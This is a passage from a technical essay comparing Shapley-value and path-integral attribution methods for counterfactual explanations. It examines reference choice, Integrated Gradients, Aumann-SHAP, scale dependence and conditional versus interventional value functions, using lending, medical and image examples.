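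A confidence interval for the average share doesn't reveal the large shares of opposite sign behind it. The 95% interval for the hour's average share ran from −36 to 15 with 100 randomly chosen references, and from 0.0 to 5.1 with the full test set. The narrower interval shows only that the average is small. It also doesn't account for the choice of background. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) explains that even replacing a dataset with a few cluster centres changes the quantity being estimated.

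### Derived trends

A share doesn't tell the applicant whether to raise or lower a feature. With one counterfactual she can look at the change itself, but with a hundred she needs a summary. Albini and colleagues therefore report a "derived trend" alongside each share:

$$\tau_i=\operatorname{sgn}\Bigl(\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}c_i^{(k)}-x_i\Bigr)$$

A feature's trend is +1 if its average value across the counterfactuals is higher than its value in x, −1 if it is lower, and 0 if the two are equal. In one illustration, two inputs have similar Shapley values and the same most important feature, but one needs a lower value of that feature to get a better decision (trend −1) and the other needs a higher value (trend +1).

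Averaging the counterfactuals can also make the trend misleading. Suppose a model refuses a loan with a term of 24 months but would approve 18 or 30 months, with everything else the same. The two counterfactuals average 24 months, so the trend is zero, even though the loan term accounts for the entire difference in score. With counterfactuals at 20, 20 and 36 months, the average is just over 25 and the trend is +1, although two of the three have a shorter term. The trend has no clear meaning for a feature such as occupation, whose values have no natural order.

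### Why not compare her with everyone, or everyone approved?

CF-SHAP builds a new set of references for each applicant, whereas the usual and simpler choice is to use the training set for everybody. Watson's experiment on German credit data shows how the training set can fail to explain a refusal. The average score is 0.70 and approval requires 0.74. An applicant he calls Ruth scores 0.73, so the model refuses her. Compared with the training set, her shares add up to +0.03, which explains why she scored slightly above average but not why the model refused her. Albini and colleagues add that when an applicant's value for a feature is better than most people's, the feature may seem to protect her from refusal, even though improving it further could be her easiest way to approval.

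Another candidate is the set of training inputs with a different label, such as people who repaid their loans. But a label records what happened to a person, and the model's prediction may differ from it. Some of the people in this set would get the same refusal as the applicant.

Comparing the input only with inputs that received a different decision from the model avoids that problem. Merrick and Taly tried this on a loan application whose predicted risk of default was 0.28, high enough for the lender to refuse it. When they compared it with all applications, the credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had a share of 0.00. When they compared it only with accepted applications, the shares were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts had the largest share in both cases, at 0.10 and 0.11. Merrick and Taly draw on research in psychology, which suggests that people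 explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. To explain why an essay got a B+, they would compare it with essays that got an A−, not with all the essays.

Albini and colleagues object that many approved applicants have far better scores than this applicant needs, or differ greatly from her in other ways. Someone with a new account and no mortgage learns little from being compared with homeowners who have banked there for decades. The applicant can also relate more easily to a few similar customers than to the whole customer base.

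This argument is convincing if the explanation is meant to help her get a better decision. But the two references differ only in degree. If counterfactuals don't have to be close to the factual input, every input with a different decision is one, and CF-SHAP with enough neighbours includes them all.

The references should at least be realistic. Merrick and Taly also took a person whom an income model rated unlikely to earn over $50,000 and tested references with values drawn uniformly from each feature's range. Capital gains got a share of −0.79, nearly the whole difference. Almost every uniformly drawn reference has capital gains, but more than 90% of people in the dataset, including this person, have none.

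### References at a chosen score

Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, chooses references by their score and doesn't require them to be close to x. His reference distribution is the distribution of real inputs X, restricted to those with a score of f₀:

$$Q=P\bigl(X\mid f(X)=f_0\bigr)$$

By default, f₀ is the model's average score. Since few inputs have exactly that score, his software takes a fixed number of training inputs with scores close to f₀ and adjusts the selection until their average score is as near to f₀ as possible. The shares then add up to f(x) − f₀, apart from any small gap between that average and f₀. The selection involves no random sampling, so the same model and data give the same background each time.

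Using counterfactuals instead of the training set as the reference can change the attribution even though both have an average score of f₀, because the value of a partial coalition also depends on the references' features. Hentschel's example is the model f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − 1)² + x₂, where both features are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. The average output is 2 and the output at the input (0, 0) is 1, so the difference to divide between the features is −1.

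Because the model adds a separate term for each feature, a feature's share is its term at x minus the average of that term over the references. Over the whole population, the two terms average 2 and 0, so the shares are 1 − 2 = −1 for x₁ and 0 − 0 = 0 for x₂. In Hentschel's background of 101 inputs with outputs near 2, the terms average about 1.44 and 0.56, so the shares are about −0.44 and −0.56. The share of x₂ is now negative because inputs with an output near 2 tend to have a high x₂, and zero is low compared with those values.

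Hentschel also compares his method with an earlier one by Izzo and colleagues, which uses a single artificial point at the chosen score as the reference. Although the point has that score, it lies far from most of the data in this example. Over a large sample of inputs, the average shares are 1.68 and −1.62 with the artificial point, compared with 0.62 and −0.56 with the 101 real inputs.

The default level wouldn't help Ruth, because the average score is 0.70 and her shares would again add up to +0.03. For questions like hers, Hentschel suggests using inputs near the decision threshold instead. Her shares would then add up to about −0.01, which is how far she fell short of the threshold.

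| References | Close to x? | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | Not required | The model's average |
| Inputs with a different label | Not required | Depends on the data |
| Inputs with a different decision | Not required | Often far beyond the threshold |
| CF-SHAP's counterfactuals | Yes | Usually somewhat beyond the threshold |
| Real inputs near the average score | Not required | About the model's average |
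| Real inputs near the threshold | Not required | About the threshold |

Hentschel uses the same references for everyone, and they can lie on either side of the threshold. This difference from CF-SHAP matters more than the one he draws between his real inputs and its generated counterfactuals, because Albini and colleagues used real training inputs in their main experiments. Using the same references makes two applicants' shares easier to compare. But someone near the threshold may be forty years older than Ruth, and her age would then get a share that a counterfactual with her own age would have set to zero. If few inputs have scores near the chosen level, the method also has to accept inputs with scores further away, and Hentschel recommends reporting the resulting gap.

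### References chosen for one person's purposes

Watson lets the person who wants the explanation help choose the references. That person specifies the outcome to compare with, the features to hold fixed, and how the other features may vary. Watson calls the inputs that meet these conditions a relevant subspace.

For Ruth, he uses successful applicants with similar demographic characteristics as the references. Among the things she is willing to change, the loan's length now has the most negative share, −0.115 on a log-odds scale. She has asked for 26 months, about twice the group's average. The loan amount has a positive share, although it is also above the group's average. Her age has a share of −0.168, which suggests that the references didn't match her on age.

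Watson adds a rationality axiom to the usual ones. It requires references that lead the person to the decision with the highest expected benefit, given her preferences and beliefs. Two applicants with identical data can therefore need different explanations. Suppose another year of education or a larger savings balance would each be enough to change the outcome, and both would take the same time and money. An applicant who wants to go back to school is then better served by the explanation about education.

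The axiom is hard to apply because someone has to quantify those preferences and beliefs, or at least rank the alternatives. Albini and colleagues object that Watson gives no concrete guidance on selecting the references or turning the shares into actions. Watson deliberately lets the user choose the candidate sets for his algorithm.

That freedom also lets people search for the explanation they want. Watson replies that sometimes no inputs will meet a person's conditions, that statistical tests can expose results based on only a few inputs, and that everyone should state which references they used. These safeguards would catch some abuses, but a lender could still play down the role of age by choosing a large group of approved applicants of the same age as the person it refused. Age would then get a share of exactly zero.

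## Dividing the difference along a path

CounterShapley does not use the model's scores for partial changes, such as a quarter of the rise in income in the loan example, or half of each of the three changes. Belahcen and Mussard consider this a flaw, because two features can produce an interaction without having the same role in it.

The alternative is to move from x to c gradually, changing all the features together, and to track how much each one adds along the way.

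### Integrated Gradients

The best-known method of this kind is Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). It follows the straight line from a reference to the input. With x as the reference and c as the input, the points on the line are x + α(c − x), where α runs from 0 to 1. At α = 0.5, every changed feature is halfway between its values in x and c.

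Over a very short stretch of the line, the score changes by roughly the sum, over all features, of the slope of the score in that feature times the feature's own small change. Adding up one feature's terms along the whole line gives its share:

$$\text{IG}_i=(c_i-x_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x+\alpha(c-x)\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

The shares add up to f(c) − f(x), and a feature with the same value in both inputs gets zero. In practice, programs approximate the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points.

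The slope at just one end of the path can miss an effect completely, although it is simpler to use. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises with x until x = 1 and is flat afterwards. Its output rises by 1 between x = 0 and x = 2, but its slope at x = 2 is zero.

Economists already had the same formula for dividing the cost of a joint project among people with different demands. They call it the Aumann–Shapley method, after Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley's 1974 book about games with so many players that each has a negligible effect on the outcome.

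Researchers have used Integrated Gradients with counterfactuals. *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (2021) applies it between a real image and its counterfactual. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) uses a generated healthy version of a medical image as the reference. It also averages over a set of such versions, much as CF-SHAP does.

### Small steps as players

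Sundararajan and Najmi connect Integrated Gradients to the Shapley value by picturing a box with x and c at opposite corners. Each order of the K changes is a walk from x to c along the edges of the box, and the Shapley value averages over these walks. Integrated Gradients integrates along the diagonal through the inside of the box.

Each feature's change can also be divided into m equal steps, with every step treated as a separate player. A random order of the steps is then a random walk through a grid inside the box. If m is large, almost all of these walks stay close to the diagonal, because at any point about the same fraction of each feature's steps is done. For a smooth model, the Shapley values of a feature's steps therefore add up to approximately its Integrated Gradients share. *On the discrete version of the Aumann-Shapley cost-sharing method* (Sprumont, 2005) builds cost shares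 in the same way, with each unit of each good as a player.

Aumann-SHAP, the method of Belahcen and Mussard, does this separately for each interaction dividend. Let t list the fraction of its change that each feature in a group u has completed. The interaction that has built up by that point is

$$r_u(t)=\sum_{T\subseteq u}(-1)^{|u|-|T|}f\bigl(x^{(T)}(t)\bigr)$$

where the input x⁽ᵀ⁾(t) moves the features in T by their fractions and leaves all others at their factual values. This is the alternating sum behind the ordinary dividend, applied to partial changes. It is zero as long as any feature in u has yet to move, and it reaches the full dividend Δ_u at the end. The steps divide it by their Shapley values, and each feature collects what its own steps receive.

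With m = 1, this is the equal split, so the result is the ordinary Shapley value. As m grows, a feature's share of the dividend approaches an integral of the slope of r_u along the diagonal, provided the slopes of r_u are continuous. Each feature also keeps all of its separate effect. Summed over all the groups, the limit is exactly the Integrated Gradients share. Aumann-SHAP adds a breakdown of that share by interaction and a formula that avoids listing every coalition of steps.

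### A product with unequal powers

Belahcen and Mussard test their method on a model whose interaction term is x₁x₂², with both features going from 0 to 1. Neither change has any effect on this term alone, so the whole difference of 1 is an interaction, and the ordinary Shapley value gives each feature 1/2. On the straight line, both features equal α, so the path shares are

$$\text{IG}_1=\int_0^1\alpha^2\,d\alpha=\tfrac13,\qquad \text{IG}_2=\int_0^1 2\alpha\cdot\alpha\,d\alpha=\tfrac23$$

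With two steps per feature, there are six ways to order the steps. Each step of x₁ adds half the current value of x₂².

| Order of steps | x₂ at the first step of x₁ | x₂ at the second step of x₁ | Share of x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 1, 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| 1, 2, 2, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2, 1, 1, 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2, 1, 2, 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 5/8 |
| 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
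| Average | | | 5/12 |

For any m, a given step of x₁ is equally likely to come after 0, 1, 2 or any other number of the m steps of x₂. The share of x₁ is therefore the average of (k/m)² over k = 0, …, m:

$$\frac{1}{m+1}\sum_{k=0}^{m}\Bigl(\frac km\Bigr)^2=\frac{2m+1}{6m}$$

This is 1/2 for m = 1 and falls towards 1/3 as m increases. At m = 50 it is 0.337, slightly more than the paper's 0.333.

*Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) gives the general rule behind this example. If the reference is zero, Integrated Gradients divides a product of powers in proportion to the exponents, here 1 to 2. The paper supports the path view with the example x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, where both features go from 0 to 2. Integrated Gradients gives 100/101 of the total to x₁ and 1/101 to x₂, while the Shapley value gives each half, which does look crude if you can see the formula.

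### The scale of measurement

Belahcen and Mussard call the shares of 1/3 and 2/3 the "ground truth" and describe the gap between 1/2 and 1/3 as a permanent bias in the ordinary Shapley value. But they calculate this ground truth with the Aumann–Shapley integral, which is also the limit of their method. Their test confirms that the grid calculation converges in line with their theorem, but it can't show that the limit is the right answer.

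A change of scale is a better test. If the data record the second feature as z = x₂² instead of x₂, the model becomes x₁z. The endpoints are still (0, 0) and (1, 1), and every input gets the same score as before. But each path share is now the integral of α, which is 1/2. The shares change because the straight line in z is a curve in x₂; when z is 0.5, x₂ is about 0.71. The ordinary Shapley values stay at 1/2 because they use only the endpoints' feature values.

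The path share of x₁ depends on the scale used for x₂. If the second feature is recorded as x₂ᵏ, the share is k/(k + 2), which is 0.9 for k = 18, and a suitable k gives any share between 0 and 1. This dependence on scale also weakens the example with the hundredth power, because measuring the first feature as x₁¹⁰⁰ restores the equal split.

The midpoint between salaries of £20,000 and £80,000 is £50,000 in pounds but £40,000 on a logarithmic scale. A lender that takes the logarithm while preparing the data, rather than inside the model, could therefore change every path share without changing any applicant's score. Linear changes of unit, such as from pounds to dollars, don't change the shares.

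Economists noticed this problem much earlier. *Ordinal proportional cost sharing* (Wang and Zhu, 2002) repeats an example in which the cost of travelling from two places is t₁ + √t₂ + t₁√t₂, where t₁ and t₂ are distances. When both distances equal 1, the Aumann–Shapley shares are 5/3 and 4/3. If travel times replace the distances, the cost formula becomes t₁ + t₂ + t₁t₂ and the shares become 3/2 each.

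### What each rule gives up

In *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus* (1995; published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 1999), Friedman and Moulin reduce the choice between these rules to a choice between axioms. They consider only additive methods that charge nothing for a good that never affects the cost. Among these methods, the axioms in each row of the table lead to the method beside them.

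| Axioms | Method |
|---|---|
| Scale invariance and demand monotonicity | Averages over orders, including the Shapley value |
| Scale invariance and average-cost pricing | Aumann–Shapley |
| Demand monotonicity and an upper bound on shares when the goods are alike | Serial cost sharing |

No other combination of the four axioms is possible. The demand monotonicity axiom, which Sundararajan and Najmi used to uniquely identify Baseline Shapley, therefore rules out average-cost pricing.

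Average-cost pricing means that if the cost depends only on the total quantity, everyone pays the same price per unit. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate it with (x₁ + x₂)³ as the input goes from (0, 0) to (5, 1). Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36, in the ratio 5 to 1, and Baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46. If x₁ were wages and x₂ rent from a lodger, both in thousands of pounds, the Integrated Gradients answer would be hard to dispute, because a pound of rent affects the output exactly as a pound of wages does. The same reasoning covers weighted sums, so in a logistic regression each path share is proportional to the feature's weight times its change. This isn't generally true of the Shapley values of the predicted probability.

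In exchange, the path rule violates demand monotonicity. An example is again the function that returns the smaller of two numbers, starting from (0, 0). For the input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives the whole increase of 1 to x₁, which is the smaller number all along the line, while the Shapley value splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues, who use this example, consider it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer. If x₁ then rises from 1 to 4, the output rises to 3, and Integrated Gradients gives all of it to x₂. Raising x₁ increased the output but lowered the share of x₁ from 1 to 0, whereas its Shapley value rises from 0.5 to 1.5.

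Sprumont (1998), in *Ordinal cost sharing*, strengthens scale invariance to an axiom called ordinality, which requires shares to stay the same under essentially any increasing change of scale, including squares and logarithms. He uses ordinality to justify the Shapley value for costs and notes that the Aumann–Shapley method violates it. No additive method that gives null players zero can satisfy both ordinality and average-cost pricing.

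Sprumont therefore proposes a proportional rule that isn't additive. The rule first rescales the goods so that each has a marginal cost of 1 along the line, then divides the total in proportion to the rescaled quantities. Wang and Zhu extend it to more than two people, and their existence theorem requires the slopes to stay above some positive number. The slopes of x₁x₂² are zero at the starting point, so the theorem doesn't cover that example.

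For most counterfactuals in lending, ordinality seems the more important property. Age, salary and the number of open accounts have no common unit, and there is no reason to think that they change at matching rates for an applicant. The path rule is more convincing when the features are quantities of the same kind, such as several sources of income or the pixels of an image.

### Other paths

The straight line is one of many paths. Friedman (2004), in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, proves that additive methods of sharing costs are sums of path methods. The Shapley value is the average over the K! paths along the edges. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal shares to two features with the same role and the same values. The Shapley value also gives such features equal shares, but only by averaging over several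 paths.

In *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) separate the choice of path from the division along it. They prove that, for a given smooth path, the Aumann–Shapley integral is the only division that satisfies a short list of axioms, but which path to take remains an open question. The integral multiplies each feature's slope by that feature's rate of change at each point on the path.

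Researchers have proposed many paths. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) lists one that first moves the features with the smallest slopes, one that gradually sharpens a blurred image, and several that try to keep every intermediate point realistic. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) describes a path through the internal representation of an image generator, so that each intermediate point is a generated picture. Its formula multiplies a pixel's total change by the average slope along the path. Pixels don't change at an even rate along such a path, so these products may not add up to the difference in score.

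Zhang and colleagues choose the path by optimal transport, which matches a whole reference distribution to the data while minimizing the squared distance moved. In the ideal case, each input's path is again a straight line, starting from a reference point that the matching selects. The method doesn't help much when someone has already chosen x and c. Squared distance also depends on the scale of each feature, so the earlier problem remains.

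### Categorical features

A path needs intermediate values, which many features don't have. For example, there is no value 40% of the way from renting a home to owning one. For such a feature, Belahcen and Mussard take a weighted average of the scores of two valid inputs. At 40% of the way, the score is 0.6 times the score for renting plus 0.4 times the score for owning.

This keeps the dividends intact, but it also forces the score to change at a constant rate in that feature. If every feature in an interaction is categorical, the interaction at t is Δ_u times the product of the fractions in t. This product is symmetric in the features, so they get equal shares at every m. For these interactions, Aumann-SHAP with this rule therefore gives the ordinary Shapley value.

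In the paper's main example, an applicant gains a checking account and clears a poor credit history. Belahcen and Mussard describe both changes as switches between 0 and 1. The interaction between them is worth about 0.132, so an equal split would give each 0.0659. Aumann-SHAP instead gives 0.1143 to the checking account and 0.0176 to the credit history. Averaging the scores for both features would have produced equal shares, so the models must have scored inputs with a fractional value for at least one feature, and the unequal split depends on their scores for these impossible applicants.

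### Kinks and tree models

Integrated Gradients also needs slopes, and Sarpong and Commey list differentiability along the straight line among its conditions. Many neural networks have kinks where the slope is undefined. These usually do no harm if the line only crosses them, but the line can also run along a kink. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) warns of this for networks built from ReLU and max functions. For example, if a model returns the larger of its two inputs, the whole line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) lies on the kink and the path shares are undefined.

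Tree models pose a bigger problem. Their scores are flat except for sudden jumps, so integrating the slope gives zero for every feature even when the score has changed. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore consider Integrated Gradients inapplicable to tree ensembles. *Generalized Integrated Gradients* (2019) extends the Aumann–Shapley approach to such models by separating a model into a continuous part and a piecewise constant part and crediting the features for each.

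Aumann-SHAP can run on trees because it only needs scores on a grid, but Belahcen and Mussard's limit theorem doesn't cover trees. For example, a tree might give a score of 1 if x₁ is above 0.3 and x₂ is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. When both features go from 0 to 1, whichever crosses its threshold last gets the credit.

| Steps per feature | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary Shapley) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
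| 5 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Limit | 0 | 1 |
| Limit, with x₂² in place of x₂ | 1 | 0 |

On the diagonal, x₁ always crosses its threshold first, so x₂ gets the entire attribution. If the data contain the square of x₂ instead, its threshold moves to 0.25 and x₁ gets the entire attribution, even though the tree makes the same predictions. Belahcen and Mussard recommend starting with ten steps for boosted trees, but in this example the result with ten steps is still far from the limit.

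### The experiments with Aumann-SHAP

Three of the paper's experiments compare the two ways of splitting interactions on real data.

On the German Credit data, the applicant who gained a checking account also changed three other features, including her credit history, and her score, the lowest of three models' predictions, rose by 0.6569. Using five steps per feature raised the checking account's total share from 0.3331 to 0.4389 and lowered the credit history's from 0.1772 to 0.0934. The checking account ranked first either way, but the credit history dropped from second to third.

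Belahcen and Mussard then compared rankings for 138 low-scoring applicants, using a boosted-tree model and counterfactuals averaging 2.51 changes. The two methods ranked the features differently in 17 cases, or 12.3%. The paper calls this a measure of faithfulness, but it only counts disagreements and doesn't show which ranking would have served those 17 applicants better. The limit theorem also doesn't cover this kind of model.

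The heart-disease experiment uses a boosted-tree model trained on a dataset of 303 patients. It compares one healthy patient, the factual, with a counterfactual patient who has heart disease, higher cholesterol, a lower maximum heart rate and greater ST depression, an electrocardiogram measure. The three-way interaction between these features accounts for 0.0103 of the score. An equal split gives each feature 0.0034, while Aumann-SHAP gives cholesterol −0.0044, heart rate 0.0069 and ST depression 0.0077.

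Belahcen and Mussard describe the positive share for cholesterol as a sign error that could misdirect treatment, but about one hundredth of the score is weak evidence for that claim. The sign change affects only cholesterol's part in this one interaction. Its total share also includes its separate effect and its interactions with each of the other two features, and none of these shares measures what cholesterol does in the body.

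The third experiment uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The input to a neural network is an image of a 1, and the counterfactual is an image of a 7 that differs from it in 109 pixels. Belahcen and Mussard ranked the pixels by their shares, changed them to their counterfactual values in that order, and recorded the network's probability for a 7. A larger area under the resulting curve means that the probability rose sooner.

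| Order of pixels | Changes to reach 0.5 | Changes to reach 0.9 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann-SHAP | 4 | 6 | 0.8928 |
| Ordinary Shapley | 5 | 6 | 0.8916 |
| Size of the pixel's change | 14 | 21 | 0.5823 |
| Random (average of 200) | – | – | 0.1094 |

The paper's abstract highlights a 3.5-fold reduction in edits, from 14 when pixels are sorted by how much they change to 4 with Aumann-SHAP. The ordinary Shapley value has nearly the same advantage over sorting. The two Shapley methods differ by one pixel and 0.0012 of area, on a single pair of images. Belahcen and Mussard estimated the shares from random orders, 200 for Aumann-SHAP, so a gap this small could come from sampling alone.

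## What a coalition stands for when features depend on one another

CounterShapley treats each changed feature as one player, so whether a dataset records a fact in one column or several affects every feature's share.

If a model returns x₁x₂ and both features go from 0 to 1, each feature gets 1/2. If the dataset stores the second feature in two columns and the model multiplies all three numbers, the output rises only when the last of the three switches, so each gets 1/3. The share of x₁ drops from 1/2 to 1/3 even though x₁ hasn't changed. If the model needs only one of the two columns, the share of x₁ rises to 2/3, because switching x₁ raises the output in every order in which it doesn't come first.

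| How the dataset stores the second feature | Share of x₁ | Total share of the second feature |
|---|---|---|
| One column | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two columns, both needed | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Two columns, either one enough | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Grouping solves this problem by treating the two columns as one player, so they always switch together and x₁ gets 1/2 again. Adding up the columns' shares afterwards doesn't solve it, since the total is still 2/3 or 1/3. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, propose aggregating the individual Shapley values of dependent features, which makes a long explanation easier to read, but the number of columns still affects the result. Grouping first and adding up afterwards give the same total if no interaction combines several of the group's columns with a feature outside it.

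Grouping is clearly right for one-hot columns. This encoding gives each category its own column, with a 1 for the category that applies and a 0 for the rest. A counterfactual that changes someone from single to married therefore changes two columns. If these columns are separate players, one mixed input describes a person who is both married and single, and another describes a person who is neither. Meulemeester and colleagues raise this problem as an objection to SHAP, but CounterShapley has it too unless the user groups the columns.

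It is less clear where grouping should stop. Income, debt, savings and occupation depend on one another to some extent. A lender that put them in one group would avoid many strange combinations, but the group might receive the whole difference in score, and the applicant would not learn how much each feature contributed.

### Impossible combinations

Even with sensible groups, separate facts can rule each other out. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, give an example from census data, where a mixed input can combine the marital status "never married" with the relationship "husband". A careful search can ensure that the counterfactual is plausible, but the mixed inputs between it and the factual may still be implausible. With K changes, there are 2ᴷ − 2 mixed inputs.

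Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, consider a dataset whose third feature is the product of the first two. Suppose the factual is (1, 1, 1) and the counterfactual is (2, 3, 6). CounterShapley would score all eight combinations of these feature values, but only the factual and the counterfactual obey the product rule. The training data contains nothing like the other six, so the model's scores for them depend on how it extrapolates.

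Kumar and colleagues describe an attack that exploits the artificial inputs KernelSHAP creates. Slack and colleagues built models that discriminate illegally on realistic inputs but behave differently on the artificial ones, so KernelSHAP's explanations make the models look fair.

The user can easily fix the problem with the product feature by computing x₃ from x₁ and x₂ in every mixed input and no longer treating it as a player. This leaves four inputs, all of which obey the rule. But no exact formula links income to debt, and researchers disagree about what should happen to one such feature when the other switches.

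### Three meanings

Researchers have proposed three main answers:

| Meaning | Features outside the coalition | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Switching | Keep their factual values | How does the model respond if only these inputs change? |
| Conditioning | Take values typical of people with the switched values | What score would we expect if we knew only the switched values? |
| Causal | Change if the switched features affect them | What score would follow from making these changes in the world? |

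Switching is the value function of CounterShapley. With X standing for a randomly chosen real input, the other two are

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=c_S\bigr]$$

$$v_{\text{causal}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=c_S)\bigr]$$

The *do* is Judea Pearl's notation for setting a feature's value from outside instead of observing it. If we see someone carrying an umbrella, we expect rain, but handing out umbrellas doesn't make it rain.

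Many papers call switching "interventional" because it intervenes on the model's inputs, although it ignores the effects of intervening on the real features. Other names for switching are "marginal" and "off-manifold". Conditioning is also called "observational" and "on-manifold".

Both formulas start from the average score when no feature has switched. To divide f(c) − f(x) for a single pair, a user can either set the value of the empty coalition to f(x) or explain x and c separately and subtract x's shares from c's. The two methods give the same answers in the two examples that follow, where both features go from 0 to 1.

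Suppose the model is f = x₁, and x₂ always equals x₁ in the data. Switching x₁ alone from 0 to 1 raises the output to 1, and switching x₂ alone does nothing, so their shares are 1 and 0. If we instead condition on the features we know, then knowing that x₂ is 1 tells us that x₁ is also 1, so the expected output is 1. Whichever feature is added first therefore gets all the credit, and since each comes first in half of the orderings, each gets 1/2.

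Suppose the model is f = x₂, both features change from 0 to 1, and raising x₁ causes x₂ to rise by the same amount. Switching each feature's value while holding the other fixed gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, because the output depends only on x₂. In the causal version, setx₁ to 1 also raises x₂ to 1, so the output rises to 1. Setting x₂ to 1 directly has the same effect on the output. Whichever feature is set first therefore gets the full change of 1, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature 1/2. Some researchers allow only orders in which causes come before their effects. That leaves one order, which gives 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂.

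| Model | Cause | Switching | Conditioning | Causal | Causes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = x₁ | x₁ causes x₂ | 1 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| f = x₂ | x₁ causes x₂ | 0 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 and 0 |
| f = x₂ | x₂ causes x₁ | 0 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |

The data could be identical in all three rows of the table. Switching depends only on which feature the model uses, and conditioning depends only on how each feature is statistically related to the output. The last two columns of the table also require knowing the direction of causation.

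Sarpong and Commey note that when the reference is the whole population, as in ordinary SHAP, switching and conditioning agree only if the features are independent. Kumar and colleagues object to Shapley values even when the features are independent. If a model multiplies several such features that each average zero, every feature gets the same share, including one whose value is far larger than the others. The objection seems weak, because every factor is needed to move the product away from zero, and how large a feature's value looks depends on its unit.

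### The case for switching

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend switching by separating a person's real features from the numbers that someone types into the model. The real features may cause one another, but the typed numbers don't, so one can change the income field without changing the debt field and the model will still produce a score. Explaining the model as a piece of software therefore requires no theory about incomes and debts in the world. The first example above is theirs, except that they start from the average output of 1/2. They think it absurd that conditioning gives credit to x₂, which the model ignores.

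They also tested both approaches on linear models, using simulated data and then smartphone recordings of human activity. They took a feature's correct share to be its weight times the difference between its value and its average. Conditioning produced larger errors than switching. But for a linear model, the switching formula gives this same product, apart from sampling error, so the test shows how far the two approaches differ but doesn't show which is right.

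CF-SHAP and You, Bian and Cao's method for trimming counterfactuals also use switching. The "joint distribution" in the title of You, Bian and Cao's paper pairs whole inputs with whole counterfactuals and doesn't describe how features depend on each other. Switching suits their purpose well because they want to know what the model will do with an input that includes only some of the changes.

The main argument against switching is that it requires the model to extrapolate. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) created 10,000 data points with 20 features each. In a normal point, all 20 features were noisy copies of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the 1% of points that were outliers, the first five features were copies of the opposite value. A detection model classified every point correctly, and a good explanation of an outlier should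 have given the five largest shares to those five features. Switching failed to do this in a quarter of cases when the noise was lowest and in two-thirds when it was highest, while conditioning failed much less often.

The mixed inputs caused this, because combining some features from a point near 0 with others from a point near 1 makes a new outlier. The calculation itself produced the outliers that the model was meant to detect.

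A close counterfactual would have prevented this failure. If it corrects the first five features and leaves the other 15 unchanged, those 15 are null players and get zero attribution. Some extrapolation remains, though, because an input with only two of the five features corrected is still unlike anything in the training data.

### The case for conditioning

Aas and colleagues want a coalition's value to be our best prediction of f(c) when we know only the features in the coalition. The conditional expectation is best in that it minimizes expected squared error. They warn that the independence assumption in KernelSHAP can lead to very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) cites the stronger argument that only conditioning is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. That argument works if a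 coalition stands for partial knowledge. Janzing and colleagues would reply that a coalition stands for a partly changed input, and that evaluating this input requires no probabilities when there is a single reference.

The most persuasive evidence for conditioning comes from an experiment on hidden use of a sensitive feature. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new model made the same predictions as the old one for 98.5% of the data. With switching, the average share attributed to sex fell to zero, but with conditioning the two models had similar explanations. A model can avoid the column for sex and still recover the information from other columns, such as whether someone is a husband. An auditor who relied on switching would therefore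 see a model that appears harmless, even though it treats almost everyone as the old one did.

To check what conditioning measures, they also trained a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of ten yes-or-no features about drug use, and calculated how much accuracy each feature added on average. The results agreed with the conditional Shapley values of a single forest trained on all ten features. Conditioning therefore comes close to measuring how useful each feature is for predicting the outcome, at least when the model is good.

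Conditioning makes Shapley values a poor guide to which features a model uses. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. Seven of the ten features had no effect on its predictions, but conditioning gave them non-zero shares. Someone who had removed a feature from a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that the model still used it. Kumar and colleagues point out that some researchers consider such indirect influence worth detecting, because a lender can use a neutral-looking feature as a proxy for a protected one. Whether the non-zero share is an error or a useful finding therefore depends on what the auditor wants to know.

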